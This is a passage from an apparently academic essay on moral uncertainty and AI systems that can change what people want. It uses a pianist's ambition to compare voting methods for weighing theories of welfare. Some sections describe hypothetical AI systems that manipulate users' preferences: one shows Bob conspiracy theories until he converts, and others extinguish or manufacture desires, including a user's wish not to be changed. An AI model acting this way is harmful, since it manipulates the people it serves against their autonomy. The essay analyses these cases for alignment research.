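These figures describe only the adviser's choices. Someone who follows My Favourite Theory at c = 0.1 needn't believe that frustration is ten times as bad on the extinguishing theory as on the satisfaction theory. An adviser can therefore use these rules without saying how the theories truly compare, but must still make some other choice that has the same effect on the pianist, such as how to count theories, how to turn ranks into numbers, or what happens if talks fail.

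There is little reason to use My Favourite Theory or the Borda rule when c is small, because the adviser then has some basis for comparing the theories and these rules do not use it. At p = 0.4 and c = 0.1, both rules require the adviser to extinguish the woman's ambition because of an objection that is slight even on the extinguishing theory.

A sceptic has a better case on the pure cessation view, but the rules disagree there. At p = 0.55, the adviser should help the woman reach the stage under My Favourite Theory, but help her stop wanting to under the Borda rule. Nash bargaining, with "leave" as the fallback, gives her a one in ten chance of reaching the stage. If the theories are incomparable, facts about how much is at stake on each can't show which answer is right.

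## How the scale steers an AI that can change what people want

The pianist's adviser chose only once, when the pianist already wanted to perform. An AI system that learns from experience makes thousands of choices, and some of them determine what people will want when it next chooses. The exchange rate then affects which desires people have, and under one method those desires also affect the exchange rate.

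### Several theories in one agent

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some *state*, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. From these rewards it learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in every state. Designers normally use a single reward function, which cannot represent uncertainty about what is worth rewarding. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, presented what they describe as the first concrete implementation of an agent with this uncertainty.

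Their agent has a separate choice-worthiness function for each theory. For each one, it learns to estimate how much choice-worthiness will follow in total if it takes a given action now and keeps to its policy afterwards. These estimates are on unrelated scales, so the agent needs a unit for each theory. It calculates the variance of a theory's estimates across the actions available in a state, averages this variance over the states it meets, and takes the square root. The result, σ, is the theory's typical spread. The agent then takes the action with the highest total:

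Σ (credence in theory T) × (estimate for the action on T − mean estimate on T) / (σ of T)

Ecoffet and Lehman call this *variance voting*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defended the variance method on geometric and voting-power grounds, but in Ecoffet and Lehman's version the agent's experience, rather than a fixed prior, determines how much each kind of decision counts.

Their other method, *Nash voting*, gives each theory the same budget of votes to spend for or against any action during an *episode* (a series of decisions with a beginning and an end). The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. In training, the theories' votes adapt to one another, ideally until no theory could do better by voting differently. Unlike Nash bargaining, this involves no negotiation and needs no fallback.

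Variance voting follows from Nash voting if every theory has to vote in line with its actual preferences. A theory can then choose only the zero point and the unit of its votes. Suppose that a vote twice as large uses four times as much of a theory's voting budget. The zero point that uses the least budget is the mean, and a theory that uses its whole budget divides its values by their standard deviation, σ. Ecoffet and Lehman prove this on the simplifying assumption that the sequence of states is fixed.

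The proof depends on the quadratic cost. If a vote's cost equals its size, the zero point that minimizes total cost is the median, and the result is MADAM, the method that equalizes average distance from the median. Ecoffet and Lehman use this simpler cost in their main experiments with Nash voting because the quadratic one made training unstable. Like the geometric argument, the proof assumes squaring from the start, so it gives little independent support for variance over its rivals.

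### Experiments with trolleys

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on trolley problems set on a small grid. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can flip a switch to divert it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while a theory of duties counts only harm that the agent causes. During training, X varied between 1 and 10 and the credences changed from episode to episode, so Ecoffet and Lehman could see what the trained agent chose for any combination of the two. Each result comes from a single run of ten million steps, which is enough to show how the methods differ but not how reliably they differ.

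With Nash voting, the theory with more credence always determined the choice, whether using the switch would save one extra person or nine. With only one decision to vote on, each theory's best strategy was to use all its votes, however little was at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw *Stakes Insensitivity*. It was less severe when the agent faced two trolleys in a row without knowing how many people the second would threaten, because saving votes then became worthwhile. For a single decision about the pianist, Nash voting would lead to the same choice as My Favourite Theory.

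The other flaw, *No Compromise*, appeared when the agent could also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, and when the side track had two people on it.

| | Push the man | Use the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Theory of duties | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is large, the switch is a sensible compromise because it is nearly the best option for a utilitarian and avoids what the theory of duties treats as the worst option. Nash voting never selected it, apart from small artefacts. Training each theory against an opponent of unknown type made tactical voting harder and occasionally produced the compromise.

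Variance voting avoided both flaws, since it selected the switch when the credences were fairly similar and its choice depended on the number of people at risk. As with other broad methods, a theory can count for more in some decisions than in others, because σ is an average over many states. Suppose we reduce the original problem to one choice between two tracks, with X equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. The agent then needs a credence in utilitarianism above 0.84 to divert the trolley from two people, but only above 0.37 to divert it from ten.

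Under variance voting, however, adding an option the agent never takes can change its choice. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on the theory of duties. The agent never took it, but in many cases it stopped using the switch and did nothing instead. The new action increased the spread of utilitarianism's scores far more than the spread of its rival's scores, so the utilitarian case for using the switch got less weight. In the simplified version, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Nash voting was immune to this problem. A hopeless fourth option caused the same kind of reversal for the pianist.

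Doomsday can be deleted from the list only while every theory rejects it, as both do here. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favours doomsday would put it back on the list, even if the agent had very little credence in that theory.

Another experiment concerns decisions made in stages. A guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. Lying and then not pushing is pointless according to utilitarianism and wrong according to the theory of duties, yet agents trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, often did this. Q-learning estimates an action's value for each theory as if that theory will also determine the next step. Utilitarianism therefore weighed heavily in favour of the lie, but the theory of duties then prevailed in the decision about pushing. Variance voting avoids this mistake by estimating what will follow from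 the agent's actual compromise policy. An adviser without this correction might encourage the pianist's ambition today because the satisfaction theory favours fulfilling it tomorrow, and then refuse to help her tomorrow.

### A scale that depends on the agent's own choices

The pianist's case shows how much σ depends on the states an agent meets. Suppose each state concerns one desire, and we compare the satisfaction theory with the pure cessation view, so c = 1. If the system can fulfil, extinguish or leave the desire in every state, the average variances are 2/3 and 2/9, and k is 1.73, as before.

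Suppose that extinction is possible in only one state in ten, and that in the others the system can only fulfil the desire or leave it. In those other states, fulfilling the desire scores 1 and leaving it scores −1 on the satisfaction theory, so the variance is 1. On the pure cessation view, both options score −1, so the variance is zero. The average variances over all states are 0.967 and 0.022, and k is the square root of their ratio, about 6.6. When the system could either fulfil or extinguish a desire, it should then fulfil it only if p exceeds 0.868.

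| Share of states that offer extinction | k | Fulfil if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.73 | 0.634 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.74 | 0.733 |
| 1 in 10 | 6.60 | 0.868 |
| 1 in 100 | 21.2 | 0.955 |

In variance voting these shares depend on the agent's policy, because what it does now affects which states it meets later.

Suppose each new client has a desire that the system can fulfil, extinguish or leave. If the system extinguishes it, the client doesn't come back. If the system fulfils it, the client returns nine times, and on each return visit the system can only keep the desire fulfilled or let it become frustrated. For simplicity, suppose the system evaluates each visit separately. Its credence in the satisfaction theory is 0.8, so the odds in that theory's favour are 4 to 1.

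If the system extinguishes every desire, it meets only new clients. Then k is 1.73, below 4, so it should start fulfilling desires. But once it does, nine visits in ten are return visits, k rises to 6.6, and it should go back to extinguishing them. Neither policy is stable for any credence between 0.634 and 0.868. At 0.8, the scale is stable only if the system fulfils about 32 per cent of new desires, chosen at random.

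Ecoffet and Lehman construct an abstract case with the same structure. An agent has equal credence in two theories that disagree about an initial choice, and the stakes are equally high according to both. Either option leads to a second decision, which has higher stakes according to the theory that favoured that option. That theory's spread therefore increases, its votes shrink, and the agent switches to the other option, where the same thing happens to the other theory. Their algorithm would alternate between the options for ever. They outline another algorithm that could settle on choosing each option half the time, but they didn't test it. In their experiments, the spreads did settle.

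Nash voting might allow a more deliberate form of influence. Ecoffet and Lehman wonder whether a theory could gain by steering the agent into situations where other theories have a lot at stake, so that those theories use up their votes, but they did not investigate this.

Choosing a theory at random is risky when an action is irreversible. Ecoffet and Lehman discuss a rule that picks one theory at every step, with a probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and follows that theory's ranking. If the agent has even a tiny credence in a theory that favours pressing a doomsday button, and it keeps drawing, it will eventually press the button. Extinguishing a desire may be irreversible too. If the adviser has only 10 per cent credence in the extinguishing theory and makes a new draw every month, the chance that the pianist will lose her ambition within two years is about 92 per cent.

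A designer could avoid the cycles by fixing σ before the system has any clients. The agent would then be an ordinary reinforcement learner with a constant k and one reward function, a weighted sum of the theories' choice-worthiness. But the designer would still have to base σ on some set of cases, presumably those used in training. A system trained on cases that all offer extinction would have a k of 1.73, while one trained on cases that seldom offer it would have a much higher k. The training cases would serve as the fundamental prior, although the designer may have chosen them for reasons unrelated to desire.

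### Credences that depend on the option

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent's credences in moral theories should vary with context, because some theories are less reliable guides in some contexts. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital has time to enter only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin, which many patients will need if a military blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Choosing the left room on utilitarian grounds requires a forecast about the blockade, and the small robot has too little time and computing power to make a good one. The robot should therefore have less credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates the left room than when it evaluates the right.

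Under one of their rules, the robot multiplies its initial credence in a theory by a reliability score between 0 and 1, then rescales the credences to add up to 1. If it starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory of duties, and the utilitarian forecast for the left room has a reliability of 0.1, its credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.13 for that room. It stays at 0.6 for the right room.

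Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can then choose an option that is worse than another on every theory. In a variant of the example, one theory is act utilitarianism, which relies entirely on forecasts. The other is two-level utilitarianism, which uses forecasts only when no rule applies. A rule about saving lives covers the right room, so only two-level utilitarianism's evaluation of that room remains reliable.

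| | Credence, left room | Value, left room | Credence, right room | Value, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected value | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although the left room is better on both theories. Szabo and Modgil don't consider this a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

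But the result depends on where each theory's zero is. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, the gap between the rooms stays the same, but the left room now scores 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. When credences vary by option, MEC therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit, which makes the theories harder to compare.

It seems better for the pianist's adviser to keep its doubt about whether she will succeed separate from its doubt about which theory is right. If it can't predict whether she will succeed, it should lower its estimate of her chance of success, which matters on both theories. It shouldn't treat its difficulty in predicting as evidence that fulfilled desires are worthless.

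### What the reward stands for

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what the numbers in a reinforcement learner could mean morally. A reward comes in degrees, so it can't represent rightness or wrongness, which do not. They think it could represent a reason for or against an action, or how good the action is in some respect. Either way, they think one reward function isn't enough, because an action usually has several kinds of reasons for and against it. They also argue that an agent's moral reasons and its own goals need separate reward functions, because otherwise there is no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral.

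The functions in variance voting represent competing theories of welfare, rather than different respects in which an action can be good or bad. A run can be both unpleasant and healthy, but the satisfaction theory and the pure cessation view can't both be right about whether the pianist gains from her concerts. The scaled and weighted total isn't an amount of welfare on either theory, and only ranks her options given the adviser's doubts about which theory is right.

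If it would be wrong for an AI to remove the woman's ambition without her consent, even if she would be better off, the reason is a moral one and not part of a theory of welfare. No value of k can represent it, so a designer who wants the system to respect such reasons has to add them separately.

### Making wants and removing them

So far the adviser has dealt only with desires that people already have. Suppose it can also give people new desires and satisfy them at no cost. On a proactive satisfaction theory, which counts new desires, each new satisfied desire of strength 1 adds 1 to a person's welfare. On the extinguishing theory it subtracts c. Creating the desire is therefore better than not creating it when

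p/(1 − p) > k × c

This is also the condition for fulfilling the pianist's desire instead of extinguishing it. In both cases the system compares a person who has a satisfied desire with the same person without that desire, and on these theories it doesn't matter whether the person already had the desire.

If c is the same for all desires, the system therefore has only two policies. It should create satisfied desires without limit when the odds exceed k × c, and extinguish every desire it can when the odds are lower. Suppose p = 0.6 on the pure cessation view. If k is 1, as it is when the anchor is the badness of frustration, each satisfied desire is worth 0.2, so a system that could affect a thousand desires should create them all. If k is 2, as under range normalization, each is worth −0.2, and the system should remove them all.

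At c = 0, none of the theories counts against creating wants, so any credence in the proactive theory is enough to favour creating them.

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. If only the total amount of preference satisfaction matters, everyone should enter the machine, a conclusion Zinke thinks many people will find counterintuitive.

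The machine also shows that the proactive theory gives the pianist's own ambition no priority. On that theory, fulfilling her ambition scores 1, and so does replacing it with an equally strong desire that a fact about fish satisfies. On the extinguishing theory, both options score −c. The options therefore tie whatever p and k are, and if teaching her takes even slightly more effort than replacing her ambition, replacement ranks higher. The verdict "fulfil" protects her ambition only if the system can't replace it with another desire.

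Under narrow range normalization, the ability to create desires also changes the scale. At p = 0.6 and c = 1, a system that can fulfil, extinguish or leave the woman's desire should extinguish it, because k is 2. Suppose it can also fulfil the desire and add two new satisfied ones. This option scores 3 on the satisfaction theory and −3 on the pure cessation view. The ranges become 4 and 3, so k falls to 1.33 and the new option is the best one. Unlike the doomsday action, the system would actually take this option. It would have rejected creating satisfied desires at k = 2, and it favours creating them now only because gaining the ability to do so lowered k.

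### Whose evaluation counts

These problems also arise outside theories of welfare. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems whose actions can change how people evaluate what happens to them. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, it gets the highest total score by converting him whenever there are more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained to maximize engagement, such as recommender systems, implicitly have an objective of this kind.

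Scoring each moment by the preferences a person has at the time is close to a proactive satisfaction theory. A reactive version gives an AI no reason to create desires, because a new desire adds nothing to the person's welfare. On the extinguishing theory, the new desire subtracts c. An AI with any credence in the extinguishing theory should therefore not create the desire if c is above 0. If c = 0, the AI is indifferent.

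The reactive version doesn't stop the system from removing existing desires. With extinguish at 0, as in the model, the system keeps the pianist's ambition only if the odds exceed k × c. A strict reactive theorist would score extinguish at −1. At k = 2 and c = 1, this lowers the required credence from 0.667 to 0.5.

Giving so much weight to people's present desires also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that always uses a person's initial preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it should keep showing him conspiracy theories for ever. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them at the start, even if he would later have questioned them. Carroll and colleagues call this problem *reward lock-in*.

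"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change and finds faults in all of them. Some favour influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. For the pianist, doing nothing means leaving her to want the concerts in vain, which on both theories is worse than extinguishing the desire. An AI that is cautious about changing people can therefore lead to an outcome that is bad on both theories.

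Zinke suggests, for illustration, a rule that we first try to satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. A teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice might then gain from discovering painting or sport. Zinke doubts that anyone who values only the total amount of satisfaction can justify this rule, because its appeal seems to rest on autonomy. That doubt is convincing if the satisfaction theory is proactive. A reactive theorist has a welfare-based reason not to manufacture wants, though the hypnotist's harpsichord case remains a problem for reactive theories.

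### When desires differ

If c varies between desires, the rule applies to each desire separately. At k = 2 and p = 0.6, the odds are 1.5, so the system should fulfil desires with c below 0.75 and extinguish the others.

| c | Expected value of a fulfilled desire | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | fulfil |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | fulfil |
| 0.75 | 0 | indifferent |
| 0.9 | −0.12 | extinguish |
| 1 | −0.20 | extinguish |

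This looks much more like the advice a thoughtful person might give. An extinguishing theorist who objects mainly to ignorant craving might set c at 0.2 if the pianist loves the music and understands what a career involves, and at 0.9 if she mostly wants to humiliate a former rival. The system would then help her reach the stage in the first case and let go of the rivalry in the second.

But the dividing line depends on the exchange rate as much as on the credences. If k were 1, the line would be above 1 and the system would fulfil every desire. If k rose to 6.6, the line would fall to 0.23, and the system would switch from fulfilling a moderate desire with c at 0.5 to extinguishing it, although the desire itself hadn't changed. A mixed policy also doesn't prevent the system from manufacturing desires. On a proactive theory, it should still create as many satisfied desires with c below the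 line as it can, and replace a desire above the line with one below it.

The extinguishing theory needn't imply that an AI should extinguish its users' desires at all costs. It also has little to do with some other uses of Buddhist thought in AI research. For example, *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) proposes loosening an AI's fixation on its own goals, not removing the desires of the people it serves.

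### The wish not to be changed

Many people would object to an AI that removed their ambitions, and that objection is itself a desire. Suppose the pianist also has a desire of strength 1 that nobody change what she wants. Let c be 1 for both desires, and keep k at 2.

If the system fulfils her ambition, it satisfies both that desire and her wish not to be changed. If it extinguishes only the ambition, she still has the wish, but it is frustrated. If it removes the wish as well, she has neither desire.

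| | Satisfaction theory | Pure cessation view |
|---|---|---|
| fulfil the ambition | 2 | −2 |
| extinguish only the ambition | −1 | −1 |
| extinguish both desires | 0 | 0 |

Compared with extinguishing only the ambition, fulfilling it gains 3 on the satisfaction theory and loses 1 on the pure cessation view. Fulfilling it is therefore better when 3p exceeds 2(1 − p), or when p is above 0.4. Without the wish, p had to be above 0.667, so the wish considerably widens the range of p for which fulfilling her ambition is better than extinguishing it.

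The protection disappears if the system can remove the wish too. Fulfilling the ambition then gains 2 on the satisfaction theory and loses 2 on the pure cessation view, and the threshold returns to 0.667. Zinke replies similarly to the objection that changing people's preferences violates their higher-order preferences (preferences about their own preferences), arguing that one only has to change the higher-order preferences first. In this case, the woman would no longer mind losing the ambition.

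Zinke notes a possible exception. A person might wish that nobody interfere with any of her desires, including this wish. Removing the wish frustrates it. Whether this affects her welfare depends on whether the satisfaction theory still counts the wish once it is gone. If it does, extinguishing both the wish and the ambition scores −1 on that theory instead of 0, and fulfilling the ambition is better when p is above 0.571. If the theory also counts her past ambition, the score is −2 and the threshold is 0.5. There is some reason to count the wish but not the ambition, since removing the wish frustrates it while she still has it, whereas the concerts would have taken place years later.

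A stronger wish not to be changed protects her much less if the system can remove that wish too. If the system leaves a wish of strength w in place, the ambition survives when p/(1 − p) exceeds 2/(1 + 2w), which approaches zero as w grows. If the system can remove the wish and the satisfaction theory ignores past desires, the wish's strength makes no difference, and the threshold for p stays at 0.667. If the theory counts the past wish, the odds must exceed 2(1 + w)/(1 + 2w), so even an extremely strong wish lowers the threshold only to about 0.5. On the pure cessation view, a strong wish is a heavy burden whether or not others respect it, so she gains more from losing a stronger wish.

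A wish counted in the sum can therefore never act as a veto. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose keeping some preferences out of the sum. They argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so the task is to govern this influence rather than eliminate it. Their framework includes both an estimate of a person's well-being and *meta-preferences*, which limit how a system may change her. The system may choose only policies within these limits, no matter how much another policy would improve the total.

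One of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, *reflective endorsement*, measures how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole course of events when she looks back on it with her final preferences. This could rule out an AI that talked the pianist out of her ambition and left her with regrets, but not one that removed both desires without leaving any regrets. Another constraint, *inner coherence*, requires that a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values don't conflict too strongly. A woman with fewer desires may well be more coherent. To protect the pianist, Kanwal and Tran would have to rely on their further aim of limiting manipulation, and apply it to what the system does at the time, whatever she thinks of it afterwards.

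If such a limit ruled out extinguishing her desires without her consent, the system could only fulfil them or leave them as they are. These options are equally bad on the pure cessation view, and fulfilling them is better on the satisfaction theory. The system should therefore help her reach the stage, whatever the exchange rate, as long as it has some positive credence in the satisfaction theory. For someone whose ambition is hopeless, the same limit would leave only frustration. Without the limit, the system should extinguish both of that person's desires unless p is above 0.8, even if the satisfaction theory counts the past wish not to be changed.
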